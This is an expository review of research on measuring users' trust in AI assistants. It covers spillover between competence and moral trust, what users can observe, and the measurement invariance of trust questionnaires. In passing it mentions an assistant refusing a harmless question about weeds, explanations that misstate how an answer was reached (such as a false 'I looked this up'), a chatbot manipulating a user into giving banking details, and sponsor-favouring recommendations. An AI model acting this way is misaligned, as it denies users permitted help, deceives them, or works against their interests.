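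With full separation, selling the data lowers the privacy rating by four points and doesn't change the accuracy rating, so the spillover is zero. In the middle column, it lowers privacy by four points and accuracy by one, so the spillover is 25%. With a pure halo, people report one overall impression twice. Both ratings fall by two points, so the spillover is 100%.

Across the four versions, the correlation between average accuracy and privacy ratings is 0 in the first column, 0.47 in the second and 1 in the third. A survey of real products could not distinguish these cases if every assistant were good at both things or bad at both, because the correlation would then be 1 in all three columns. Adding the two ratings together would not distinguish full separation from a pure halo either, because the sums are the same in every row.

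By the same formula, the university comparison gives a spillover of about 50% from privacy to perceived hallucinations (0.62 points divided by 1.23). This is not a fair estimate, because privacy was not the only thing that differed.

Doubts about an assistant's ethics can reasonably lower users' trust in its accuracy, since a developer that breaks a promise about data may also exaggerate how accurate its assistant is. An experiment can measure how much one belief affects the other, but not whether that effect is justified.

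### One accident with two explanations

Researchers often distinguish competence violations, which come from inability or error, from integrity violations, which involve dishonesty or moral failure. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of social chatbots, uses this distinction. An experiment on military teamwork shows that the kind of violation people think they have seen can matter a great deal.

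In Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, 44 students, nearly all Dutch, each played a scout on two simulated missions. A virtual soldier or a virtual four-legged robot led the way and warned of explosives. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, without harming the scout. On one mission, the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had knowingly chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from one to five before the explosion, just after it and again after the explanation. The table gives the three averages in that order.

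| Quality | Error: the sensor was too weak | Choice: the quickest route |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0, 2.4, 3.0 | 4.2, 2.4, 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.8, 3.1, 3.8 | 4.0, 3.2, 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9, 3.0, 3.8 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.2 |

The explosion lowered all three ratings. On average across the two missions, ability fell by 1.8 points, benevolence by 0.8 and integrity by 0.9. If the explosion counts as a failure of ability, the spillover to benevolence was 44% of the drop in ability, and the spillover to integrity was 50%. But the students did not yet know why the explosion had happened. Some may have suspected that the partner was careless with their lives, in which case they were judging its motives directly.

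The ratings then diverged after the partner explained itself. When it blamed its sensor, benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, while ability recovered only partly. When it said that it had put speed first, ability rose and benevolence fell, each by about half a point. A halo effect alone could not move two ratings in opposite directions. The students also liked the partner less when it had chosen speed, so dislike did not simply lower every rating.

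By the end, benevolence ratings were 1.1 points lower when the partner had failed to protect the scout by choice rather than by error, while ability ratings were only 0.2 points lower. The spillover to ability was therefore about a fifth of the difference in benevolence, or nearly a third after adjusting for slightly different starting ratings. Because both missions included the same failure, the spillover reflects the effect of learning the partner's motive.

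The pattern was similar for the human and the robot, with 22 students in each group. This gives some support for applying moral questions to machines, but the support is limited because both partners were on-screen characters controlled by an experimenter. The study is also only a weak test of a pure competence violation, because some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner that carried it. Users might similarly excuse an assistant if they learn that its search tool failed.

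An older experiment with a small physical robot also points this way, but its sample was too small to provide more than weak evidence. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which scores performance trust and moral trust separately. Because of technical problems, only 14 of 24 people provided usable data. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). With so few people, a real fall in performance trust could easily go undetected. Showing that moral trust fell further would require a direct comparison of the two changes.

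### When errors look like bad character

People judge human experts' character partly by their mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants rated an adviser who either made errors or did not. Errors lowered ratings of the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) extended the work from academic advising to medicine. Errors there also lowered trust in the expert and ratings of their character, and the effects did not differ systematically between the two fields.

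A general bad mood is an unlikely explanation. In some conditions an AI assistant supported the adviser, and a bad mood would have lowered ratings of that assistant too, but they did not change significantly when the adviser made errors. However, the AI may have gained some credit for correcting the adviser, which could have hidden a small general effect.

This spillover from competence to character may be weaker for AI assistants, because many people would blame a chatbot's wrong answer on the limits of the technology, whereas a careless adviser has neglected a duty. The two studies do not test this, because the AI's role was to correct the human's errors. A direct test would have an assistant make the same mistakes as the adviser and compare how far their integrity ratings fell.

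Moral failures can also reduce trust in an assistant's accuracy, because users may see bad conduct as bad performance. In the interview study *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people looked at seven invented ChatGPT conversations, each containing a moral violation such as unfairness, betrayal or dishonesty. The study's subtitle describes the behaviour as "discordant non-performance", which suggests that a moral failing is a failure to do the job. For some violations, users can reasonably lower their ratings of both ethics and accuracy. They could do so if an assistant lied about a tax deadline, because it would be dishonest and also give the wrong date.

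Trust in an assistant's handling of privacy should be easier to separate from trust in its accuracy, since an assistant can leak a secret and still answer correctly. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested LLM agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Some used personal information without regard to the user's privacy preferences, and others respected those preferences. Respecting them reduced privacy concern (regression coefficient −1.39) and raised trust (0.88) and willingness to use the agent (1.10). Agents that did not personalise at all had similar advantages over those that disregarded preferences.

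The experiment is therefore good evidence that a privacy problem can reduce trust, which the university comparison could only suggest. But its outcomes do not show whether participants also thought the careless agent was less capable. Someone could lose trust in it purely because of the privacy problem and still expect it to do the task well. Testing this requires a separate rating of performance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an experiment on flattering assistants, scored performance trust and moral trust separately.

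### Would people use a capable AI with the wrong motives?

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested whether beliefs about motives and skill affect what people do. They had 400 Americans play a game for small sums of real money. Each person had ten tokens and could send any number to another player, described as a human or an AI agent. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could then return any amount. A short description presented the other player as either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who wants what is best for themselves, and gave them a skill rating of either 1 or 10 out of 10. Motive and skill were varied independently.

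People sent the well-meaning AI 6.32 tokens on average and the self-interested one 3.47. They sent well-meaning human players 6.31 and self-interested ones 4.85, so self-interest reduced the amount sent more for the AI than for humans. Skill mattered much less. Across humans and AI together, highly skilled players received 5.56 tokens and unskilled ones 4.89. Motive accounted for about 10% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained, and skill for about 1%. The effect of skill did not depend on motive, so being good at the game did little to make up for selfishness.

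These results show that people can act on doubts about an AI's motives even when they know it is capable. They do not show that motives matter more than skill in general, because the game requires little skill from the other player. The sender needs a partner who will give money back, and skill may not make a selfish partner any more likely to do so. Skill could easily matter more with a tax assistant, since a well-meaning one that gets the figures wrong is of little use. The University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots what influences trust*, about an experiment with an imaginary chatbot called Conversea, highlights competence and integrity among the qualities that promote trust.

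Samson and Zaleskiewicz checked that participants had understood the descriptions. Participants rated players with good motives as friendlier and more trustworthy (4.91 against 3.01 on a seven-point scale), and skilled players as more competent (5.76 against 3.14). Samson and Zaleskiewicz do not report whether good motives also made a player seem more competent, or whether skill made a player seem friendlier. Those two comparisons would have measured how much each trait affected judgments of the other, and the team could still calculate them from its existing data.

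None of these experiments varies an AI assistant's accuracy and ethics independently and reports both ratings for every version, as the tax example does. The best available evidence comes from the simulated missions. It is supported by Liu and colleagues, who found that a Chinese label lowered human-like trust in a chatbot but had no detectable effect on trust in its functionality. In both cases, people learned something specific about an AI's motives or origin that revealed little about its skill, and their opinion of its skill changed little or not at all. People separated the two judgments much less after the unexplained explosion, when they saw a bad outcome and had to guess at the cause.

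Performance trust and moral trust are partly separate, and how much they differ depends on what users know. If a bookkeeper reads that her assistant's developer sells conversations to advertisers, she may well keep trusting its tax answers but refuse to enter her clients' names. If she sees one client's name in an answer about another, she can't tell whether the cause is a technical fault or the developer's disregard for privacy, and she has reason to rate the assistant lower on both kinds of trust.

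## Can users observe the qualities they are asked to rate?

How much users distinguish an assistant's accuracy from its ethics depends on what they know about each, and some qualities are much easier to find out about than others. The bookkeeper can check a tax answer but not what happens to her clients' figures, yet in PT-LLM-8 she rates accuracy and privacy on the same scale, as if she could judge both equally well.

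### Four conditions for an accurate judgement

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which Schlicker and colleagues proposed, adapts a theory of how people judge one another's personalities. Someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes may conclude that the stranger is an extravert. They see only the talk and the clothes, and they may be wrong. On this model, people judge AI systems in the same way, and their judgement is accurate if perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness. That depends on four conditions:

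- *Relevance*: some cues are closely related to the quality in question.
- *Availability*: the user has access to those cues.
- *Detection*: the user notices them.
- *Utilisation*: the user interprets them correctly and gives them the right weight.

The first two depend on the system and its developer, and the last two on the user. A failure at any point can make the judgement inaccurate.

Suppose the bookkeeper wants to know whether her assistant gets tax rules right. The most relevant cue is whether its answers match the official rules, and this cue is available because the tax authority publishes them. She will detect a mistake only if she checks, which she may not do when a filing deadline is near. Schlicker and colleagues list time pressure, mood and limited attention among the things that can interfere with detection.

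She can also misinterpret what she finds. If she checks ten answers and all are right, she may conclude that the assistant is almost never wrong. But an assistant that gets 5% of its answers wrong would pass ten checks about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Research cited by Schlicker and colleagues suggests that a few personal experiences influence lay people more than large-scale tests do, and that early errors affect them more than later ones. She can largely control these problems by checking more answers.

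Now suppose she wants to know whether the developer trains its models on her clients' figures. The relevant cue is what the company does with conversations. The assistant's assurance that it keeps secrets is much less relevant, because the assistant may have no reliable information about the company's practices. She can read the privacy policy and check the settings, but she is unlikely to see a record of which employees opened her conversations.

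The bookkeeper may miss even the available cues. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), which examines what users write about these products, quotes someone who noticed that ChatGPT had replaced a setting label that mentioned model training with one that read "improve the model for everyone". She could read the new label without realising that it concerned her clients. Even if she understood it and switched the setting off, she might wrongly believe that this removed whatever the model had already learned from her. She also could not test whether the company keeps its promise by having more conversations with the assistant.

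People who cannot gather evidence themselves often rely on other people's judgements, such as a certificate, a manager's enthusiasm or a colleague's report. Schlicker and colleagues call these *secondary cues* and warn that they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. They can also be incomplete, as when a certifier sees only the accuracy figures that the designer chose to share, or fraudulent, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A high privacy rating may therefore mainly reflect good things the user has heard about the assistant.

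### Truthfulness can be checked, by those who know enough

Users can check a factual answer if they know the subject or are willing to look it up. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 ChatGPT users for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. Most could assess accuracy when they were familiar with the topic, while others relied on outside checks. This seriously limits users' ability to judge accuracy, because people often ask an assistant about things they do not know.

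An Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), asked users of generative AI whether they had ever come across errors or biased examples in a chatbot's output. About 39.5% said yes and 24.3% were unsure. The 334 people who described what they had seen reported factual errors and made-up information most often. Six described problems in high-stakes matters such as Italian law and tax, including references to legal articles that do not exist.

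The question asked about errors and bias together, so the share who had noticed a factual error may be below 39.5%. The share who had received one is probably far higher, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. The bookkeeper would notice an invented tax rule if she tried to cite it in a return, but a student who used the same rule in an essay might never find out.

### Safety shows mainly in refusals

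Most users learn about an assistant's safeguards when it refuses a request. A refusal can show that a safeguard works, as when the assistant won't explain how to make a poison, or that it is badly adjusted, as when the assistant won't explain how to kill weeds. People who never ask for anything dangerous see only unnecessary refusals, if any, so they have little evidence of how the assistant would respond to a dangerous request.

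Serious failures may also be too rare for any one person to observe. If an assistant gave dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of receiving such advice. They might not recognise it as dangerous, for example if it concerned a drug combination they knew nothing about. With a million conversations a day, the developer would have about 100 such cases a day to learn from.

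Users have often not thought about the dangers either. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) described ten scenarios to 211 people in the United Kingdom who used AI assistants at least monthly. In one scenario, a chatbot manipulated a user into sharing their banking details. Only 21.3% had heard of this happening before, although 64% thought it possible. More people were very concerned about this scenario (32.7%) than about any other. Many people may therefore rate an assistant's safety without considering a danger that would worry them a lot if someone mentioned it. The scenario did not concern any particular product, so the figures do not measure how safe the participants' assistants were.

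### Unfairness often appears only across many answers

Gaba and colleagues had ChatGPT write 40 stories each about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and a "person", in situations such as buying a car or applying for jobs. Many of these stories seemed innocent on their own. One man saw no wrong assumptions in a story about a woman buying a car, because that was what the prompt had asked for. But across the whole set, ChatGPT tended to associate men with careers and assertiveness, women with growth and emotions, and non-binary people with struggles over their identity. After a pilot study, the team decided to show participants all four versions of a story together so that they could assess bias directly, a comparison ordinary users rarely get to make.

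Even users who compare answers may need many of them to detect bias. In the 40 stories about a "person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three. A user who asked for one story would learn nothing about the balance, and one who read all 40 would learn little more, because a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time if both pronouns were equally likely. The stories came from a free version of ChatGPT in early 2024, so they are better evidence of how hard bias is to spot than of how biased current assistants are.

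Bias is sometimes obvious in a single answer. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) describes a health query in which ChatGPT wrote "As you are a Black male" although nobody had mentioned race. If the assumption had shaped the advice but ChatGPT had not stated it, the user would have had nothing to notice. In the same study, 89% of respondents recognised that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered bias themselves, and 37% were unsure.

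Ratings of fairness can also change quickly when people get information. *GLEaN* (2026) tested a way of showing the public the bias in a text-to-image model. After seeing the evidence, participants agreed less that AI treats groups equally (an average of 2.64, down from 3.39) and trusted AI outputs less (3.13, down from 3.64). Both falls were about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Both groups in the study saw evidence of bias, so neither could serve as a control, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even so, participants' original beliefs probably rested on little evidence, since one demonstration changed them this much.

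### Privacy depends on practices out of sight

Users learn little about data practices from talking to an assistant, and those practices can change while the conversations stay the same. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on users' chats with Claude only if they had explicitly agreed, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of leading developers' privacy policies. It then began training on chats unless users opted out. A Claude user who missed the announcement could have kept believing that the old policy applied. OpenAI and Microsoft already let users opt out, while Google and Meta gave them no clear way to do so. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default.

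Malki and colleagues asked their 211 participants what they knew and what they had done about it.

| Knowledge or action | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Had heard that companies may train models on chats | 75.8% |
| Had heard that a company's staff may read chats | 39.8% |
| Thought that opting out also removes what the model has already learned | 36.0% |
| Knew that they could opt out of training | 28.9% |
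| Had read the privacy policy | 23.7% |
| Had opted out of training | 7.1% |

Most people had heard about training, but far fewer knew what they could do about it. Almost half expected that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them, immediately or within a few days, but traces can remain until the company retrains the model. A user who deletes a conversation and then gives the assistant a 9 for privacy may be basing that score on a protection that does not exist.

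Lack of awareness does not fully explain why so few had opted out, because most of those who knew about the option had not used it. Training also worried participants the least of the scenarios, with 73.9% only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Some users may have decided that it does not matter.

American adults seem to know less. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 people in June 2026, 53% did not know or were unsure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that a court or the police could demand those conversations. DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in alarming results because it offers a rival chatbot that it advertises as private. The two surveys also differed in whom they asked and what they asked them. The British participants all used assistants and only had to say whether they had heard of the practice, while the American survey included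 people who did not use AI and asked what happens by default.

Better cues can help. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) added a privacy panel to a chatbot. At least seven participants said that it made them think more about privacy or take more care over what they shared, and one had not realised how much they had been disclosing. The panel drew participants' attention to their own prompts, which they could already see, but it could not show them what the company did with those prompts afterwards.

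### A clear explanation may not describe the process

An explanation is the most visible part of transparency. Users can easily judge whether it is clear, but it is much harder for them to judge whether it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. If the bookkeeper asks why an expense is deductible, the assistant may cite the right rule and apply it correctly. She can check that the rule supports the answer, but not that the model used the rule to reach it. The model may have reached the answer another way and produced the explanation afterward, as a student might guess the answer to a sum and then work out a valid proof.

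A convincing but inaccurate account could therefore earn a 10 on the transparency item in PT-LLM-8. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that transparency gives people the means to judge a system and is not in itself a reason to trust it. They also cite several studies in which technically sound explanations led people to trust or rely on AI too much. People often take mental shortcuts instead of working through an explanation, and may treat its mere presence or its length as a sign of quality.

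Users' sense of how well informed they are is also unreliable. In the *GLEaN* experiment, participants changed their minds about whether AI treats groups equally, but their ratings of how informed they felt about AI stayed almost the same (3.72 before and 3.75 after). *Beyond PII* (2025) describes earlier research in which people assumed that assistants like ChatGPT work like search engines. Someone who assumes this would probably accept an explanation such as "I looked this up" without question, even if the assistant had not searched for anything.

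### Evidence of competence and evidence of alignment

The qualities that are hardest to observe often concern motives. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask what would justify a user's trust. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which develops AI assistants. They call trust *justified* if it is reasonable given the user's evidence. That evidence has to cover *competence*, the ability to do what users expect, and *alignment*, how well something fits users' values and interests. Alignment here includes benevolence and integrity from the 1995 model of trust.

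They argue that users need evidence of both qualities from the assistant and from its developer. An assistant is trustworthy only if it has the right abilities and is aligned with the user. Its developer must therefore have the skill to build it and the motives and commitments to align it with users. For the bookkeeper, this raises four questions.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Are its tax answers correct? | Does it recommend the software that suits her, or a sponsor's? |
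| Developer | Can the company keep intruders away from her clients' data? | Will the company use that data in ways she would reject? |

She can make real progress on the first question by checking the assistant's answers. The others are harder, and the last is probably the hardest. Manzini and colleagues point out that developers know far more than users about what an assistant optimises for and which safety checks it has been through, so users have difficulty telling whether their trust in a developer's alignment is justified. In their example, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The flights and rooms may be good, so she cannot detect the arrangement from the result.

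Manzini and colleagues' work suggests that users can generally get evidence of competence more easily than evidence of alignment, although they do not make that comparison directly, but there are exceptions. They warn that people may rely on assistants for high-risk tasks, such as managing their money, without the expertise to challenge a bad recommendation. A patient may find it harder to tell whether a diagnosis is correct than to notice that a chatbot keeps recommending one brand of vitamin. Users also cannot see much of the developer's competence, because a company with poor security looks much like one with good security until there is a breach.

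Manzini and colleagues propose producing evidence at three levels. Developers should test how people interact with their assistants, publish documentation that outsiders can verify, and submit to regulators and independent auditors. Regulators and auditors are necessary because a developer has commercial reasons to present itself well and sometimes legitimate reasons for secrecy. Good documentation could reduce the need for trust, but only if somebody explains it in a form the public can use. Until then, users who rate a developer's intentions highly will often be responding to its reputation.

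### When respondents may say that they cannot judge

Questionnaires could allow for these gaps by letting people decline to give a rating. A respondent may decline because the question seems to make no sense for a machine, or because they understand it but lack the evidence to answer.

*Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark et al., 2021) examines the first reason by testing whether people think trust questionnaire items apply to robots. Participants could mark items as not applicable to robots in general, and they did so for several, such as whether a robot is principled. How often they did this changed with the scenario the team presented.

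Overall trust scores were robust to these answers, which is reassuring for researchers who only want an average total. But when respondents must give a number, a middling sincerity score can come from someone who finds a robot moderately sincere or from someone who thinks the question is absurd.

People may be less likely to reject such items for AI assistants. Assistants make statements, so people have more reason to think truthfulness applies to them than to a robot that carries boxes. The PT-LLM-8 items also describe what the user receives and avoid words for character, which should make them easier to apply to software. Lack of evidence is likely to be the bigger problem for assistants, so a questionnaire would also need a separate option for people who do not have enough information to answer.

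Schlicker and colleagues describe a user's judgement as a list of requirements with a box beside each. The user ticks the requirements the system meets, crosses those it fails and leaves a box empty when unsure. A rating of 5 out of 10 could mean equal numbers of ticks and crosses, or a list of empty boxes. Suppose 100 people rate an assistant's privacy, and the 60 who have an opinion give it an average of 7. If the other 40 choose the midpoint of 5, the overall average is 6.2. If they repeat the 8 they gave for accuracy, it is 7.4. A reader could not tell from either average that 40% of respondents had no opinion.

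People use a "not sure" option when they get one. In Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), 16% of American adults said they were not sure how AI would affect the security of their personal information, while 71% expected it to become less secure. In interviews, people can also explain why they hesitate. Some of the women Gaba and colleagues interviewed felt unqualified to judge stories about non-binary people because they were not non-binary themselves.

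If a survey offers a "cannot judge" option, some people who have an opinion will choose it to save effort. Researchers could then ask them which way they lean, to learn their opinion and get a sign of how weakly they hold it.

### Is an uninformed rating still worth having?

A defender of these questionnaires can reply that they measure perceived trustworthiness, whether or not the perceptions are well founded. If the bookkeeper wrongly believes that nobody at the company can read her conversations, her 9 for privacy accurately reflects that belief, which may also explain why she pastes in her clients' names. A company or regulator that wants to prevent such mistakes needs to know about users' false beliefs at least as much as their true ones.

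This reply holds only if respondents had a belief before anyone asked. Some may invent an answer on the spot, and that answer cannot have guided anything they did earlier. Researchers could test for this by repeating the questions two weeks later, or by adding an item about an imaginary privacy standard. If many people rated how well their assistant met that standard, researchers should have less confidence in their other privacy ratings.

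The reply also assumes that beliefs influence use, and the evidence on that is mixed. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Many participants underestimated how much data the chatbots could access, but even the best informed typically kept using them because they were useful. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 14% of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. Yet 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, parent or doctor, and many probably did so despite their doubts.

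Beliefs may affect what people share with an assistant more than whether they use one. Among the British users, 27% had removed sensitive information from their prompts, and one participant in the privacy-panel study had begun to delete or replace private details. A privacy rating might therefore predict whether the bookkeeper changes her clients' names, even if it cannot predict whether she stops using the assistant.

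## What does a total score hide, and when can totals be compared?

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant gets better at tax questions, but its developer starts training models on her clients' figures. She might raise her accuracy rating from 8 to 10 and lower her privacy rating from 4 to 2. Her PT-LLM-8 total would stay at 57, because a point of accuracy counts the same as a point of privacy when the ratings are added. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give nearly the same example.

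### How much each item counts

Even with equal weights, some items have more influence than others on who scores high. Scoring one standard deviation above average adds 2.7 points to the total on the privacy item, but only 1.7 on performance across topics. The published spreads and correlations imply that privacy accounts for about 16% of the variance in totals and performance across topics for about 10%. If all items had equal influence, each would account for 12.5%.

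In this sample the imbalance hardly matters. If researchers gave all the items the same spread before adding them, the new totals would correlate with the old ones above 0.99. Counting privacy three times would still give a correlation of 0.98. People who rate one quality highly tend to rate the others highly, so their totals fall in nearly the same order under most reasonable weights.

Weights matter more when a company compares assistants whose average scores differ on particular qualities. Suppose assistant A averages 9 for accuracy and 4 for privacy, assistant B averages 7 for both, and their other six averages are the same. B's total is one point higher with equal weights, but A's is one point higher if accuracy counts double.

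Yankouskaya and colleagues advise caution with the individual ratings because the items share so much variance. Caution makes sense for one person, whose privacy rating may move a point or two between weeks for no particular reason. It is less necessary for the average of a large group, where most random errors cancel out. Suppose 500 users answer before a change in data policy and another 500 answer after it, and the only difference is that the average privacy rating falls by half a point. That fall is about three standard errors for the privacy item but only 0.6 for the total, so the company would miss it if it looked only at the total.

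### Signs of one attitude, or parts of an index?

Researchers can treat the eight items as a *reflective* measure, in which a single attitude, the person's general opinion of the assistant, influences all eight ratings. The ratings should then correlate, and dropping an item makes the total less precise without changing what it measures.

Researchers can also treat the items as parts of an index, also called a *formative* measure. For example, a cost-of-living index combines rent and food prices, which need not move together, so a low Cronbach's alpha would not be a flaw. Dropping rent would change what the index measures. The weights are also part of the index's definition, and statisticians justify them with household spending data.

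Yankouskaya and colleagues analyse PT-LLM-8 as a set of signs of one attitude, but they say people judge trustworthiness by combining cues such as truthfulness and privacy into an overall expectation. On that description, beliefs about the separate qualities produce the overall judgement, as in an index. The choice of items also fits an index better, since a researcher looking for signs of one attitude would not need to cover eight qualities. Sun, Liu and colleagues considered this distinction when they collected items for HAITS. One source, a scale for trust in service robots, mixed the two kinds of measure, and they kept only its three reflective items, on attachment to technology.

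If PT-LLM-8 is an index, its equal weights need to be justified, and a strong first factor does not justify them. Researchers could ask users how much each quality matters to them, or find out which ratings best predict whether people act on an answer. The weights would probably depend on the task, because someone who asks for recipes has less reason to care about confidentiality than a bookkeeper. The number of items that cover a quality also affects its weight. Safety and legality overlap, so harmful content that is also illegal affects two of the eight ratings, while bias affects mainly one.

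No set of weights would be right for some users. If the bookkeeper's clients require confidentiality, even the highest rating for accuracy can't make up for a 2 on privacy. A researcher could allow for this by also reporting each person's lowest rating, or the share of users who give every quality at least a 5.

### What must be equal before researchers compare groups

Comparing the totals of two groups requires another assumption: people with the same level of trust must give the same ratings on average, whichever group they belong to. This is *measurement invariance*. Researchers test it with a model of each rating, x:

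x = intercept + loading × trust + error

"Trust" here is the factor behind the ratings, with zero usually set at one group's average. The intercept is the average rating from people at zero. The loading is how many points the rating rises for each extra unit of trust, so it can be greater than 1, unlike the loadings given earlier. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to those of the previous level.

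| Level | What must also be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure only |
| Metric | Loadings | How trust relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average trust |
| Strict | Error variances | The spread of totals as well |

Suppose users in two countries have the same level of trust and every item has a loading of 1.5, but the intercepts are 6 in Northland and 6.5 in Southland. At a trust level of zero, the average totals are 48 and 52. Southland's users score four points higher at every level of trust, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference in trust. Since PT-LLM-8 totals have a standard deviation of about 13, readers could easily mistake the gap for a modest national difference.

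Unequal loadings can make one group's total score too high at some levels of the underlying trait and too low at others. If all the intercepts are 6 but the loadings are 1.5 in Northland and 1 in Southland, Northland's users score four points higher than Southland's when both are one unit above zero on the trait, and four points lower when both are one unit below.

To test invariance, researchers fit the model to both groups, require more and more of its values to be equal across them, and see whether the fit gets noticeably worse. Yankouskaya and colleagues did this for men and women. The comparative fit index fell from 0.957, when the groups shared only the model's structure, to 0.955, when loadings, intercepts and error variances were also held equal. A fall of less than 0.01 is usually considered acceptable. This is fairly good evidence that the scale works in much the same way for British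 men and women who use an assistant regularly, although the starting model had a rather poor RMSEA of 0.105.

They tested comparisons only by gender, yet they recommend the scale for comparing groups and contexts in general. They also give a reason to doubt comparisons between countries. People may treat legal compliance as a main sign of trustworthiness where regulation is visible, but care more about transparency or privacy where it is weak.

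Sun, Liu and colleagues tested HAITS on Chinese and American users. The factor structure and loadings were the same in both groups, but some intercepts differed, so the team let those vary and established only partial invariance. Researchers can still compare average trust using a model that relies on the items with equal intercepts. Comparing raw totals is less reliable because they also include the items whose intercepts differ. The paper's conclusion that HAITS "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups" is right about gender but overstated for culture.

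The two national samples also differed in ways that have little to do with culture. In the validation survey, the Chinese respondents averaged 32 years old and 68% were women, while the Americans averaged 42 and 52% were women, and the two groups came from different online panels. Sun, Liu and colleagues found Chinese users more concentrated in the group with high trust and low perceived risk, and they point to cultural and institutional causes. Some of the difference may come from the questionnaire items or from who joins each panel.

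Unequal intercepts can hide a real difference between groups as well as create a false one. Üstün and colleagues report metric invariance (equal loadings) between men and women and no significant gender difference in trust. Equal loadings alone are not enough to support that conclusion, because women could trust AI more but score about the same as men if their intercepts were slightly lower.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the Northland example, a model with equal intercepts would fit perfectly if it estimated Southland's users' trust as a third of a unit higher (0.5 / 1.5). The researcher would then report full invariance and a real difference between the countries. The test can reveal a shift that affects some items more than others, but it can't distinguish extra trust from a shift that affects every item in proportion to its loading.

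### The habit of agreeing

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could cause such a shift. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey questions on family and gender roles in Europe, cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. It is also more common among older and less educated people, and it raises both intercepts and factor scores. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one possible mechanism, in which people first accept a statement automatically and then reconsider it, but those who lack the ability or motivation to reconsider just agree.

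PT-LLM-8 has no unfavourable items to offset the habit of agreeing with every statement. The usual remedy is to word half the items so that agreement means less trust. Someone who agrees with everything then scores near the middle, and researchers can estimate the habit by counting how often people agree with opposite statements. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a study of a short personality questionnaire, recommends this balance but warns that it won't remove the problem completely, because people may agree less readily with a negated statement than with a plain one. Unfavourable items can also form a separate factor, as they did in the Jian scale. *Modeling Wording Effects* indicates in its title that correcting scores statistically afterwards isn't a sure solution either.

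The problem may be small within one country. Gnambs and colleagues (2025) gave 1,083 people in Germany a nine-item questionnaire on attitudes to AI in work, healthcare and education. They found minimal response biases, and the scale worked the same way across sex, age, education and employment status.

Comparisons between many countries are riskier. For their survey of 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the questions and other translators translate them back into English. They also checked that differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education. They describe no test of invariance in their account of the methods, and neither precaution rules out national differences in response habits. Average perceived trustworthiness ranged from 4.1 out of 7 in Finland to 5.7 in Nigeria, but 28 of the 47 countries fell between 4.1 and 4.6. A shift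 of half a point could reorder most of those 28 countries but not close the gap between Finland and Nigeria.

The gap between richer and poorer countries in the survey probably reflects a real difference in attitudes, not just a habit of giving high answers. People in emerging economies reported more optimism about AI than people in advanced economies (82% against 61%) but less worry (56% against 64%). A general preference for high answers would have raised both. The survey can't establish exactly how much the attitudes differ.

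Exact equality is hard to achieve across dozens of countries, so researchers sometimes look for approximate invariance instead. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applies one such method, alignment, to a scale on trust in scientists in 56 countries and regions. The method yields an R², the share of the between-country variation in an item's intercepts that real differences in the factor can explain. The paper cites a warning that even an R² of 0.80 for intercepts makes approximate invariance very unlikely. Without a similar test, we can't assume that questionnaires about AI do better.

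### Comparing one assistant with another

PT-LLM-8 respondents rate the assistant they use most, and presumably most of them chose it, so average totals are a poor basis for ranking products even if the scale works the same way for everyone.

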